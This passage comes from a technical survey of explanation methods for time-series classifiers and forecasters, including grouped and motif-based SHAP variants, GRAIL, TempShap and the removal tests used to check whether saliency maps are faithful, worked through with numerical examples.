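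Window boundaries can still cut a pattern in two. In the earlier example, a model outputs the highest value in the recording, and the spike reaches 1.00 in one cell and 0.99 in the next. Suppose all the other readings are zero, like the filler. If both cells are in the same window, that window scores 1.00. If the boundary falls between them, the two windows score 0.505 and 0.495. Moving the boundary by a hundredth of a second therefore nearly halves the highest score in the map, although the model and the recording have not changed.

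Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, add that such methods do not show how channels act together. In a hospital record, a rise in heart rate may be alarming only when blood pressure falls during the same hour. Scores for time steps do not show which channels were involved, and scores for cells scatter the event over many small numbers. Their method makes a unit out of a group of channels during a stretch of time:

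1. It measures how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data, including relationships that are not straight lines, and puts strongly dependent channels in the same group.
2. For each group, it looks for moments in the series at which the distribution of the readings changes. It compares the readings before and after each possible cut, and keeps a cut if the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.
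3. Each group of channels between two cuts becomes one player, and the method estimates its Shapley value from random orders.

If heart rate and blood pressure form one group with four segments, and temperature forms another with two, there are six players, and every cell belongs to exactly one of them. The groups can be cut at different points, which makes sense because temperature changes more slowly than heart rate.

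Kim and Park report that their method did better than five other SHAP methods in removal tests on four datasets. On synthetic data, the regions it highlighted overlapped with the planted patterns 24% more than those of the best alternative. The method also ran about 3.4 times as fast as TimeSHAP on power-system forecasts.

The method groups channels and cuts the series into segments without using the model. Larger units are easier to read, but a single score doesn't show which parts of a unit the model used. If heart rate and blood pressure share a score and the model uses only heart rate, a reader may conclude that blood pressure mattered too. Similarly, the score for a long segment doesn't show whether the model used only the last minute.

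### Motifs and their context

A segment can also be a motif, a short shape that recurs in many series. The ShapeX method learns such shapes, finds the stretches of a series that match them and scores those stretches. *CoLaX* builds on this approach, starting from the observation that the same motif can mean different things in different series. For example, a fast run of heartbeats is normal during exercise but may be a warning sign at rest.

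CoLaX trains two networks of its own alongside the classifier that it explains. One learns a collection of motifs. The other summarizes the long-term course of a series, such as its trend. For a new series, the method measures how well motif *k* matches at time step *t*, and adjusts the match for the context:

adjusted match = wₖ × match × (1 + α·cₜ).

The weight wₖ depends on the whole series, cₜ depends on the time step, and the user sets α. Stretches where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold become the players. CoLaX then computes their Shapley values by running the original classifier with straight lines in place of the removed stretches.

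Suppose a motif has a match of 0.6 in each of two series, with α = 1 and cₜ = 0.5 in both. If the weight is 0.9 in the first series and 0.3 in the second, the adjusted matches are 0.6 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.81 and 0.6 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the motif becomes a player only in the first series. In the second, it scores zero unless another motif covers the same stretch.

The context therefore affects which segments get a score more than how large the scores are. Ordinary occlusion and Shapley values already take context into account because they run the classifier on the rest of the series too, so the same fast heartbeats can score differently during exercise and at rest. The paper's criticism that earlier methods treat motifs largely independently of their surroundings is more convincing for how those methods choose segments than for how they score them.

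Choosing segments with a separate network is also risky. CoLaX trains its networks to recognize the class, so they learn which stretches are informative about it, but the classifier may be using something else. If the heartbeat classifier relied on the machine's hum between beats, and the motif network had learned only the shapes of beats, the hum would not be one of the players, and its score would be zero however much the classifier depended on it.

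On synthetic data in which motifs change their meaning with context, CoLaX located the relevant stretches 30% better on average than the best alternative, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The method was built for this situation, and the paper recommends it mainly for data in which recurring motifs change in relevance.

### Counting patterns in a table

If someone already knows what kind of property matters, *What about the Latent Space?* recommends computing it and giving it to the model instead of the raw series. Feature importance can then score it like any other column. The bag of receptive fields (BORF), by Spinnato and colleagues, does something similar without anyone needing to know the relevant pattern in advance. It counts many simple patterns and puts the counts in a table.

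To turn readings into patterns, BORF slides a window along the series and describes each position with a short word. Take a window of nine readings: 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. The method

1. divides the window into three parts and averages each one, which gives 0, 3, 0,
2. subtracts the window's mean (1) and divides by its standard deviation (1.41), which gives −0.71, 1.41, −0.71,
3. replaces each number with a symbol for low, middle or high, using cut-offs of −0.43 and 0.43, which would divide normally distributed values into three equal shares.

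BORF turns a window of nine readings into a word such as "low, high, low". There are 27 possible words of this length, and each gets a column that counts how often it occurs. A series of 300 readings has 292 positions for the window. BORF can skip readings, for example by taking every second one, so that nine readings cover a longer stretch. It repeats the procedure at several scales to catch short and long patterns.

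A column such as "low, high, low" means the same thing in every series, wherever the pattern occurs. This solves the problem of the moving pulse, whose average saliency map was flat. The pulse changes the same few counts whether it comes early or late, so one can average the scores of those columns over thousands of series. Unlike many other methods that search for patterns, the procedure has no randomness, so it gives the same columns every time.

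The table omits some information. Because step 2 rescales each window, a spike and one ten times as high produce the same word. The counts also leave out where each pattern occurred, although searching the series can recover the locations. The importance scores for the columns explain only a classifier trained on the table, so a hospital that already uses a neural network on raw ECGs would learn little about that network from these scores.

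#### Patterns that are not there

Spinnato and colleagues use a linear classifier on the table, so each column's score is its coefficient times the difference between its count and the filler value.

Suppose one column counts normal heartbeats in a three-second recording. Each normal beat adds 0.2 to the classifier's score for "healthy", and the average recording contains three of them. The filler can be this average or zero:

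| Normal beats in the recording | Score with filler 3 | Score with filler 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

One can draw the score on the recording by dividing it among the places where the pattern occurs. With four normal beats and a filler of 3, each beat gets +0.05. If there are no normal beats, the score is −0.6 and the map has no place to show it, even though it may be the most important score in the explanation.

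The result is even more misleading for the recording with one normal beat. The whole score of −0.4 would go to that beat, making it look like evidence of illness. But the beat raises the score, which would be −0.6 without it, and the score is negative because other beats are missing.

A filler of zero avoids both problems because every score belongs to a beat that is in the recording. But a count of zero then equals its filler and scores 0, so the explanation doesn't show the absence. Occlusion on the original recording has the same limitation. If the recording contains no normal beat, flattening any part of it leaves the count at zero, so every cell scores 0.

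A list printed next to the saliency map can include scores for missing patterns, with entries such as "normal beat: 0 found, 3 expected, score −0.6". The missing beats could have started at many different moments, so their absence can't be assigned to a particular cell of the map. Each score in the list applies to the whole recording, as a feature-importance score applies to a whole column of a table.

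### Heartbeats, age and sex on one scale

A saliency map leaves out columns such as age and sex, and a separate list of feature importances for those columns may use a different scale from the map. GRAIL avoids this by scoring the columns and the waves of a heartbeat together, and Menadjiev and colleagues believe it is the first method for explaining time series to do so.

GRAIL describes each wave with a few named features, such as its average level, its slope and the height of its peak. To remove a feature, it draws a new value from a reference group, by default people without the diagnosis, and generates a new wave to match. To remove age, it substitutes another age. An extra feature stores the details that the named features leave out, so that the scores add up exactly.

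GRAIL combines the results with the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over orders in which the members of each group are next to each other. In the earlier model a1·a2·b, the two cells of channel *a* received 2/3 of the credit between them, but the channel scored as a whole received 1/2. If a1 and a2 form a group, *b* comes last in half of the permitted orders, so it gets 1/2, and a1 and a2 get 1/4 each. The scores of the parts now add up to the score of the whole, and a wave does not gain credit just because GRAIL describes it with more features.

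Menadjiev and colleagues tested this on 40 cases from an ECG database. The model predicted left ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber. The scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of the diagnosis divided by the probability of its absence. A score of 1.663 multiplies the odds by about 5.3.

| Unit | Mean score | Mean absolute score | Ranked first |
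|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.265 | 1.663 | 62% of cases |
| QRS complex | 0.891 | 1.430 | 33% |
| T wave | 0.141 | 0.452 | 5% |
| Sex | 0.067 | 0.238 | 0% |
| P wave | 0.077 | 0.174 | 0% |

Age had a larger average effect than the QRS complex, the part of the ECG that cardiologists mainly use for this diagnosis. A saliency map that covered only the ECG would not have shown this. Age and sex together received 24.8% of the total absolute score, so the model relied mostly on the recording. The recording's share was split among several waves and the stretches between them, which makes it easier for a single input such as age to rank first.

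A simpler check supports the score for age. Replacing each patient's age with the median, and changing nothing else, moved the log-odds by 1.149 on average, close to the mean score of 1.265. Menadjiev and colleagues also made synthetic data with two useful columns and one useless one. The useful columns had mean scores of 0.501 and 0.390. The useless column had a mean score of 0.063, which differed from zero by less than its margin of error.

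The useless column still had a mean absolute score of 0.253, because random positive and negative scores don't cancel in an average of absolute values. Sex received 0.238 in the ECG test. A score of this size may therefore be mostly noise, and some of the 24.8% may be too, although the two scores come from different models.

The ECG test also used only lead II. When Menadjiev and colleagues gave a model three leads, lead II was the least informative for this diagnosis, with 24% of the leads' total score compared with 40% for lead V1. A model with less information about the heart may rely more on age, so the high score for age may be correct for this model but a poor guide to how much a model with all twelve leads would rely on it.

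GRAIL's replacements can also be unrealistic, because it generates each wave to fit its lead and the readings on either side but draws the patient's age separately. It might, for example, combine the heartbeat of an 80-year-old with the age of a 25-year-old. GRAIL did best in faithfulness tests that used the same kind of generator to remove inputs, and often did worse in tests that used other methods.

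The work is a preprint, and most of its comparisons on real data use 20 to 100 cases. In its main example, the model classifies a 68-year-old patient as healthy according to a figure caption but as ill according to the text. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help doctors, but they plan to do a user study next.

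## Explaining forecasts by input time and forecast horizon

A weather model might take the last 24 hours of readings and predict the temperature for each of the next 24 hours, which gives it 24 outputs. The forecast horizon is how far ahead it predicts, and each predicted hour is a forecast step. An input can matter for one step and not for another, so a complete explanation needs a score for every pair of input cell and forecast step.

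Giving each channel a single score hides which input times affect which forecast horizons. Suppose the latest pressure reading raises the forecast for the next hour by 2 degrees and lowers the forecast for the same hour tomorrow by 2 degrees. Adding the signed effects gives pressure a score of 0. Averaging their sizes gives it a positive score, but a channel whose oldest reading affected only tomorrow's forecast would also get a positive score. If the pressure sensor failed an hour ago, an engineer couldn't use either score to work out which forecasts to distrust.

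### TempShap's array of scores

TempShap, the method by Zhao and colleagues, computes a Shapley value for each input cell and each forecast step. The players are the cells, and the filler for a removed cell is its channel's average in the training data. The payoff for a set S of real cells is the negative squared error at one forecast step:

v(S) = −(true value − forecast from S)².

For example, suppose a linear forecaster with two input cells predicts 14 degrees when both hold filler values. Replacing the filler with the real value adds 3 degrees for cell A and 1 degree for cell B, so the full forecast is 18 degrees.

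| Real cells | Forecast | Payoff if the truth is 20 | Payoff if the truth is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −36 | −16 |
| A | 17 | −9 | −49 |
| B | 15 | −25 | −25 |
| A and B | 18 | −4 | −64 |

If the true temperature is 20, A improves the payoff by 27 when it comes first and by 21 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 24, and B's is 8. The two values sum to 32, the amount by which the real readings reduced the squared error. A score is positive if the cell made the forecast more accurate and negative if the cell made it less accurate.

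In the weather data that Zhao and colleagues used, each input window has 24 hours and 14 channels, or 336 cells. Each cell gets a score for each of the 24 forecast steps, so one window has 8,064 scores. That is too many to read, so TempShap averages their absolute values in two ways. One average, over windows and forecast steps, shows how much each channel matters at each input time. The other, over windows and input times, shows how much each channel matters at each forecast step. Averaging over windows makes sense here because the latest reading is in the same position in every window.

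Each profile leaves out what the other shows, so finding which past hour matters for which future hour requires the full array. The absolute values also hide the sign, so a channel that improves half of the forecasts and worsens the other half can look as important as one that improves them all.

### Past error or the reason for a forecast

The last column of the table shows the scores if the true temperature is 10. The model receives the same readings and makes the same forecast in the same way, but the scores change from 24 and 8 to −36 and −12. TempShap therefore explains why a past forecast was accurate or inaccurate, not why the model made it. Zhao and colleagues call it retrospective because it cannot run until the outcome is known.

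A score based on the prediction uses the forecast itself as the payoff. A then scores 3 and B scores 1, whatever the weather does. For a linear forecaster, the two kinds of score have a simple relation:

error-based score = prediction-based score × (error with fillers only + error of the full forecast),

where each error is the true value minus the forecast. If the truth is 20, the errors are 6 and 2, so A scores 3 × 8 = 24. If the truth is 16, they are 2 and −2, and both cells score 0 even though they raised the forecast by 4 degrees. Within one forecast, all the cells share the same multiplier, so their relative sizes stay the same. Across many forecasts, however, the multiplier gives more weight to those with large errors.

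As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced the error-based payoff with the forecast itself and recomputed the average input time, weighted by importance, for nine combinations of dataset and model. The average changed by at most 0.3 hours or 0.3 days, depending on the dataset's time unit. The choice of payoff therefore had little effect on this average, although it can reverse the sign of individual scores.

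Error-based scores help find faults in a model. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a model to predict deaths from health-survey data, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in some later survey rounds. The prediction-based scores kept the same general shape, so the fault was hard to spot. Among people who had died, the error-based scores showed that the inflated weights made the predictions worse. Among survivors, they did not reveal the fault, because the model predicted a lower risk of death at higher weights and the inflated weights moved its predictions closer to the correct outcome.

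Scores based on a model's predictions and scores based on its error can also disagree about whole channels. Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) divide a forecasting model's error on new data among its predictors, then compare the result with a ranking of the predictors by their effect on the predictions. They found important discrepancies between the two when forecasting US inflation, and used simulations to examine possible causes such as overfitting and sudden changes in the economy. However, the comparison changes the data as well as the kind of score, because the prediction-based ranking uses the data on which the models were fitted and the error-based one uses later data.

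Before the outcome is known, one can still compute an error-like score by measuring the distance to the model's own full forecast instead of the truth, an option that Covert and colleagues include in their survey. In the example, the squared distance from 18 falls from 16 to 0 as the fillers are replaced, and the Shapley values are 12 for A and 4 for B. These describe which cells bring the forecast to its final value, whether or not that value is right.

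### Sampling the orders

The 336 cells have 2^336 subsets, or about 10^101, so TempShap estimates the Shapley values from random orders. One order takes 337 model runs. Each run forecasts all 24 hours, so scoring every forecast step separately needs no extra runs.

TempShap then goes through the same cells in reverse order and averages the two results. For a linear forecaster, averaging a single order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The squared error of such a forecaster contains products of at most two cells' effects, so cells interact only in pairs. Each cell in a pair comes second in one of the two orders, so averaging splits their joint effect equally, as the Shapley value requires. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove this result for any payoff in which joint effects involve at most two players.

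With three-way effects, one pair of orders is no longer enough, and more pairs are needed to get close to the Shapley values. Suppose a payoff of 1 requires cells A, B and C together. Adding the cells in the order A, B, C gives all the credit to C, and the reverse order gives it all to A. The average credits for A, B and C are then 1/2, 0 and 1/2, while their Shapley values are 1/3 each.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on hourly weather data, hourly readings from electricity transformers and daily exchange rates. For each dataset they trained a linear forecaster (DLinear) and two neural networks, a recurrent one (LSTM) and a Transformer. For DLinear, one order and its reverse gave exact scores on all three datasets, while two independent random orders, which take the same number of runs, gave scores with errors of 30% to 67%. For the LSTM on weather data, reversing the order reduced the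 error from 60% to 22%. Reversing the order did not help the Transformer on exchange rates, where the scores were still 36% off after 32 pairs of orders. Zhao and colleagues consider the details of that model's profile over input time uncertain.

### What the profiles found

In one synthetic test, one channel affected the outcome only at input positions 8 to 11, counted from the oldest reading, and another only at positions 16 to 19. The midpoints are 9.5 and 17.5, and TempShap placed the importance at 9.7 and 17.0 on average. In a variant with narrower ranges centred on 9 and 17, GroupSegment-SHAP, which scores groups of channels over segments, placed the importance at 13.0 and 11.5. However, the test favours methods that score single cells. Zhao and colleagues drew the values at each time step independently, so no cell had a near-duplicate neighbour that could share its importance.

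The profiles over input time were much less distinctive on the real data. Most were nearly flat, and the average input position lay between 11.4 and 14.3, compared with 11.5 for a perfectly flat profile. No kind of model consistently relied on more recent readings than the others.

The forecast steps made a clearer difference. Zhao and colleagues ranked the channels using only the first few forecast hours, then added later hours one by one until the ranking closely matched the one for the whole day. On weather data, this required the first 16 forecast hours for the LSTM and 17 for the Transformer, but only 2 for DLinear. A single ranking for the whole day would have been a poor guide to which channels the LSTM and Transformer relied on for the first few hours. These figures come from one training run per model and might differ in another.

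A profile of importance over input time describes one fitted model, and it isn't evidence that the series itself has a memory of the same length. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) compares forecasters of financial series that have matching errors but were fitted with different optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. LSTMs fitted with Adam relied more on recent history, while those fitted with Muon also relied heavily on older readings.

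### Redundant inputs and deletion

In the test described earlier with two nearly identical channels, TempShap's cell scores added up to about the full rise in error from removing both channels, while the scores from single-cell removal added up to only half of it. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the correlation between the channels from 0.98 to 0.20, the difference between the methods was well within the variation between runs.

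They then checked whether this makes TempShap's ranking more useful for deletion, a test that replaces the highest-ranked cells first and measures how soon the forecasts get worse. They ranked the cells on 24 windows and deleted them, 10% at a time, in 24 others. Training each of three models three times on each of three datasets gave 27 comparisons. They compared TempShap with single-cell removal and PAX-TS, a method that makes small local changes to the input.

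The result depended on whether the test replaced deleted cells with averages or with conditional fillers, which fit the remaining cells.

| TempShap ranking | Filler in the test | Wins against single-cell removal | Wins against PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores | Mean | 26 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Absolute scores | Mean | 16 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| Signed scores | Conditional | 11 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
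| Absolute scores | Conditional | 21 of 27 | 17 of 27 |

The large advantage in the first row has two sources besides better handling of duplicates. First, the test used the same filler and the same squared error as TempShap. Second, a signed ranking deletes the helpful cells first and the harmful ones last, so halfway through, the model has mostly misleading readings left. On weather data, its forecasts became worse than with fillers alone. Most of the advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues used the absolute scores, which don't separate helpful cells from harmful ones.

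Poor conditional fillers don't explain the reversal either. On the electricity data, the fillers were sometimes worse guesses than the plain average, but even without that dataset, the signed ranking beat single-cell removal in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. Their results support using signed scores to predict the effect of replacing cells with averages, but don't establish that TempShap's ranking is more faithful in general.

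### Thirty series out of 174,685

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied similar tests to grocery sales. One neural network uses the previous 90 days of sales and promotions to forecast 16 days of sales for each of 174,685 combinations of shop and product. To explain a forecast, Kechyn replaces the inputs with filler values, then restores the real values one group at a time in a fixed order. The groups include the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions. A group's share is the change in the forecast when that group is restored. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the forecast made with filler values and the actual forecast, but a group's share can change if it is restored earlier or later.

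Kechyn drew 30 series at random, ranked their input positions by importance and compared this order with a random one. On average, deleting inputs in ranked order changed the forecast faster, and inserting them in that order recovered it faster. The average gap between the ranked and random curves was 0.217 for deletion (standard deviation 0.24 between series) and 0.271 for insertion (standard deviation 0.44).

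Thirty series are enough to show that the ranking beats a random order on average. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.11 to 0.44 for insertion. The precision depends on the number of series drawn and how much they vary, so it matters little that the sample is a small fraction of the whole.

These results are much weaker evidence about any particular product. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the ranked order would do worse than a random one for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. A sample of 30 can also miss unusual products. If 1% of the series behave differently from the rest, there is a 74% chance that none of them is in the sample. Kechyn repeated the tests with five random draws of the fillers and got similar results, but this tests only the effect of the fillers, not the choice of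 series.

A random order is also easy to beat. Kechyn did not compare the ranking with a simple rule such as "most recent days first", which might have done as well. The tested ranking seems to come from a SHAP estimator that scores individual positions, rather than from the grouped explanation that the paper proposes. If so, the tests don't show that the shares for trend, season and promotions are faithful.

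### Scores from inside the forecaster

Some methods use the model's internal activity to avoid having to remove inputs. Transformers compute attention weights, which determine how strongly the network combines information from different positions. The future hour with the most attention may not be the one that matters most. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) tested this in a forecaster that uses future weather data, with 30 windows and three training runs. The median error in the timing of the forecast peak was zero in every run, but the hour with the most attention missed the observed peak by a median of 4.5, 6 and 1 hours in the three runs.

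*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) measures how far a model's internal representation moves each time the input window advances by one step. For each forecast step and lag, it adds up the movements from the latest back to that lag, giving older movements less weight, and converts the totals into shares of importance. The weights fall more slowly with age for later forecast steps.

This gives a separate column of scores for every forecast step, but the columns differ only because of the weights, which Li and colleagues chose in advance. The formula as printed also ranks the lags in the same order for every step, because a running total of movements can never fall. A test that replaces the highest-ranked lags would therefore replace the same lags for every step, so it could not show that different lags matter for different steps.

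Li and colleagues tested one model on four datasets and call their results preliminary. On weather data, replacing the top lags had a sufficiently large effect at 96.3% of forecast steps, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP. On influenza data, integrated gradients did better, with 76.1% against 67.1%.

*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) approximates the forecaster with a simpler model that has a limited memory, replaces one channel's value at one lag, and measures how much the forecast changes at the steps the user has chosen. The differences between forecast steps therefore come from the approximated forecasts, not from preset weights. The method leaves out effects between channels within the same time step, and its scores are only as accurate as the approximation.

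## Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

If a saliency map is faithful, replacing its highest-scoring cells should change the model's output more than replacing other cells. A removal test checks this without requiring anyone to know in advance which cells ought to matter. Many of the comparisons reported above, including those for TIMING, GroupSegment-SHAP and TempShap, come from removal tests.

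### The steps of a removal test

Take a three-second ECG for which the model gives a 0.90 probability of illness, and a saliency map with one score for each of its 300 cells. The test goes through these steps:

1. Rank the cells from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top 10% with a filler.
3. Run the unchanged model on the altered recording and note the probability of illness.
4. Replace the next 10%, run the model again, and continue until a chosen share of the recording is gone.
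5. Do the same with the cells in random order, and compare the two sets of outputs.

Without the random-order comparison in step 5, the results are hard to interpret, because damaging 30% of a recording often lowers the probability no matter which cells are damaged. If the ranked order lowers the probability to 0.30 and a random order lowers it to 0.32, the map is hardly better than chance.

Tests differ in how much they replace at a time. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, describe two versions for time series, both of which replace readings with averages. One replaces single readings in order of rank, and the other replaces a connected stretch around the highest-scored reading. The second version suits events that last for a while, but it can misjudge a map if the important readings are scattered or form several separate stretches. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025),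 in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, cut each series into equal regions of 2.5% or 10% of its length. They rank the regions by average score and stop after replacing half of the series.

### Deletion, insertion and the degradation score

The procedure above is called deletion. Its usual summary is the area under the curve of outputs, and a small area is good because it means that the output fell early. Insertion instead starts with only fillers and restores the highest-ranked cells first, so a good map makes the output rise quickly. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) inserts the important parts into a realistic background signal rather than a flat line.

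Deletion and insertion can score the same map differently, because insertion tests whether the highlighted cells are enough for the prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction can survive without them. For example, the earlier model outputs the highest value in a recording, which here has spike readings of 1.00 and 0.99 and zeros, like the filler, everywhere else. Shapley values split the credit almost equally between the two spike readings, while integrated gradients gives it all to the higher one. Both maps do equally well on insertion, since the reading of 1.00 is restored first and the output rises to 1.00 at once. On deletion, replacing cells in the order given by the Shapley map brings the output to 0 in two steps. With the integrated gradients map, the first step removes the reading of 1.00, and the output falls only to 0.99. The reading of 0.99 has zero credit, like the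 298 irrelevant cells, so it takes about 150 more replacements on average to reach it.

The degradation score combines two deletion curves. One removes the most relevant cells first, and the other removes the least relevant first, which should barely affect the output. The score is the average gap between the curves. With invented numbers:

| Share replaced | Least relevant first | Most relevant first | Gap |
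|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The degradation score is (0.28 + 0.45 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.41. A map with random scores would get about 0, so the test needs no separate random order for comparison. A map that ranks the cells backwards gets a negative score. Deletion alone would show that such a map is bad, but not that reversing its ranking would fix it.

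Šimić and colleagues use a version that gives more weight to early gaps, because the cells at the top and bottom of the ranking are the best test of whether the order is right. Each gap's weight is proportional to the cube of the number of steps remaining. If we count the unaltered recording as the first point of each curve, the three gaps above have weights in the ratio 27 : 8 : 1. The weighted average is 0.32, which is lower than 0.41 because the first gap is the smallest.

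#### One average for many series

A method can have a good average score and still fail on some series. Šimić and colleagues therefore also compute the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative score. If 90% are positive and 10% negative, this consistency measure is 0.80. Their Consistency-Magnitude-Index is the harmonic mean of the average score and the consistency measure, which is low if either one is low. It is 0.46 in the example, and is set to zero when the two numbers have opposite signs. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting the drop in output for every series, which would show whether an average drop of 0.4 comes from similar drops in all the series or from drops of 0.8 in half of them and 0 in the rest.

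Results can also differ by class. Suppose the filler is zero and the heartbeat model treats a flat line as a sign of illness. Replacing cells in a healthy patient's ECG then changes the prediction a lot, while replacing cells in an ill patient's ECG doesn't lower the predicted probability of illness. Equally faithful maps for these two patients might get degradation scores of 0.55 and 0.05, with a respectable average of 0.30. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) proposes a class-adjusted degradation score, which rewards a method for a high average and for similar results in every class. A low adjusted score can reveal the problem, but the filler could be the cause as easily as the method. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, cites such class differences and removal tests' sensitivity to implementation details as reasons to doubt that the tests are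 reliable on their own.

### Inputs unlike any real series

Replacing cells can produce an off-manifold recording, and the output may then fall because the input is unusual rather than because the model has lost information it used. Šimić and colleagues saw probabilities drop from 1 to 0 after one or two replacements, whichever regions they replaced. Under a deletion test, any map would then look highly faithful. The degradation score is better because both curves would collapse together, giving a score near 0, but we couldn't tell from that score whether the filler or the map was the problem.

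This makes some published results hard to interpret. *Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to 90 convolutional networks trained on ECGs. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the top-ranked 30% of the input was changed, AUROC was about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for plain gradients and 0.75 for most other methods. It was 0.92 for GradCAM, which computes blurry maps from a network's internal layers. GradCAM therefore looks like the least faithful of the twelve, but Šimić and colleagues found it one of the two best methods for convolutional networks, using tests that replaced whole regions and compared both orders of removal.

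The faster decline with gradient maps may come partly from their noise. Their top cells are scattered across the recording, while GradCAM's form a few connected stretches, and changing scattered cells makes the recording look less like a real ECG. This is a guess, since the two studies also used different networks and data. Still, a steep deletion curve is weak evidence of faithfulness if the method also spreads its changes more widely.

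Researchers have tried three ways round the problem.

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) for images in 2019. The tester removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the damaged training images and measures how much accuracy drops. Retraining ensures that the damaged test images resemble the data the model was trained on.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the retrained model may not work like the original. In the earlier example, the model uses only the spike, although the T wave also reveals the illness. When the spike is removed, the retrained model learns to use the T wave and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives a faithful map a bad score. Like LOCO for tables, ROAR retrains the model and so measures what the data contain,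 whereas deletion tests and permutation importance measure what one model uses. The retrained model can also learn the diagnosis from the positions of the removed cells, for example if the maps highlight the start of the recording for ill patients and the end for healthy ones.

Turbé and colleagues trained the model only once, corrupting each batch of series by a random amount, and later used the same kind of corruption in the removal test. They could therefore test the same model they were explaining, since it was already trained on altered inputs. They evaluated six attribution methods on three kinds of network, using one synthetic and two real datasets.

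*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) suggests that the preparation matters. It used the same test to compare SHAP maps made with different fillers, and some of its evaluation measures disagreed. In one example, accuracy fell slightly as corruption increased and then rose again, which contradicts the test's basic assumption that more corruption means less information. According to the paper, noise during training plays a key role in keeping rankings consistent.

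Šimić and colleagues reply that a hospital checking a model it already owns cannot change how it was trained. They also point out that the approach uses only one filler, random values from a normal distribution. A model trained to handle missing stretches may also spread its reliance over more of the recording than an ordinary model would, so a method that explains the specially trained model well might do worse on the one people use.

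**Generating realistic fillers.** The third approach fills each gap with a plausible piece of signal, without changing the data or the model. GRAIL does this when it computes its scores. However, the generator may put back the evidence the test was meant to remove. If two of the three beats in a recording look abnormal, a good generator may replace the third with another abnormal beat. The output then stays the same, and the third beat appears not to matter.

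The generator also has to model accurately which values are plausible. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how often real readings fell within the ranges that their generator predicted. The largest gap between the expected and actual frequencies was between 0.23 and 0.40, where 0 would be perfect, and the match was poor on the datasets where GRAIL scored best for faithfulness. They conclude that a good faithfulness score is weaker evidence of a good generator than it appears.

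### Positive and negative effects that cancel

Replacing many cells together can hide their individual effects, even if every altered input looks realistic. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60. Replacing cell A alone lowers it by 0.30, replacing cell B alone raises it by 0.30, and replacing C or D alone lowers it by 0.05. Suppose also that these effects add up when cells are replaced together. A map that ranks A and B highest has correctly found the two most influential cells, but replacing both leaves the probability at 0.60, so the test records no effect. A map that ranks C and D highest gets a better score, because replacing both lowers the probability by 0.10.

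Jang and colleagues argue that this has distorted research on time series, because tests of this kind reward methods for grouping cells whose effects have the same sign. Their remedy is the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which replaces the cells one at a time and adds up the changes along the way. For A and B, the probability goes from 0.60 to 0.30 and back to 0.60, a total movement of 0.60. For C and D, the total is 0.10. In symbols,

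CPD = the sum, for k = 0 to K − 1, of ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁,

where xₖ is the series with its top *k* cells replaced, ranked by the absolute value of their scores, and F gives the probabilities of all the classes. The bars mean that one adds up the absolute changes over the classes. With two classes each change counts twice, which makes the totals 1.20 and 0.20. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, does the same for the cells with the smallest absolute scores, and there a low total is good.

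They tested the argument on a model that predicts from intensive-care records whether a patient will die. The older measure is the share of predictions that stay the same after masking the 10% of cells ranked most important, so lower is better. For CPD, higher is better.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged | CPD over 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, by signed score | 0.855 | 0.248 |
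| Integrated gradients, by absolute score | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |

The first two rows matter most because they use the same scores and differ only in the order of removal. On the older measure, integrated gradients easily beats every newer method when inputs are removed by signed score, but loses to Extrmask when they are removed by absolute score. The older measure therefore depended heavily on whether a ranking separates positive from negative effects. This is good evidence that earlier comparisons underrated integrated gradients.

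Ranking by signed score can be reasonable. A doctor who asks which readings support a diagnosis wants the positive ones first, and deleting readings in that order is a sensible check. CPD instead measures how much readings move the prediction in either direction. It is unfair to compare a signed ranking with one from a method that cannot tell the directions apart.

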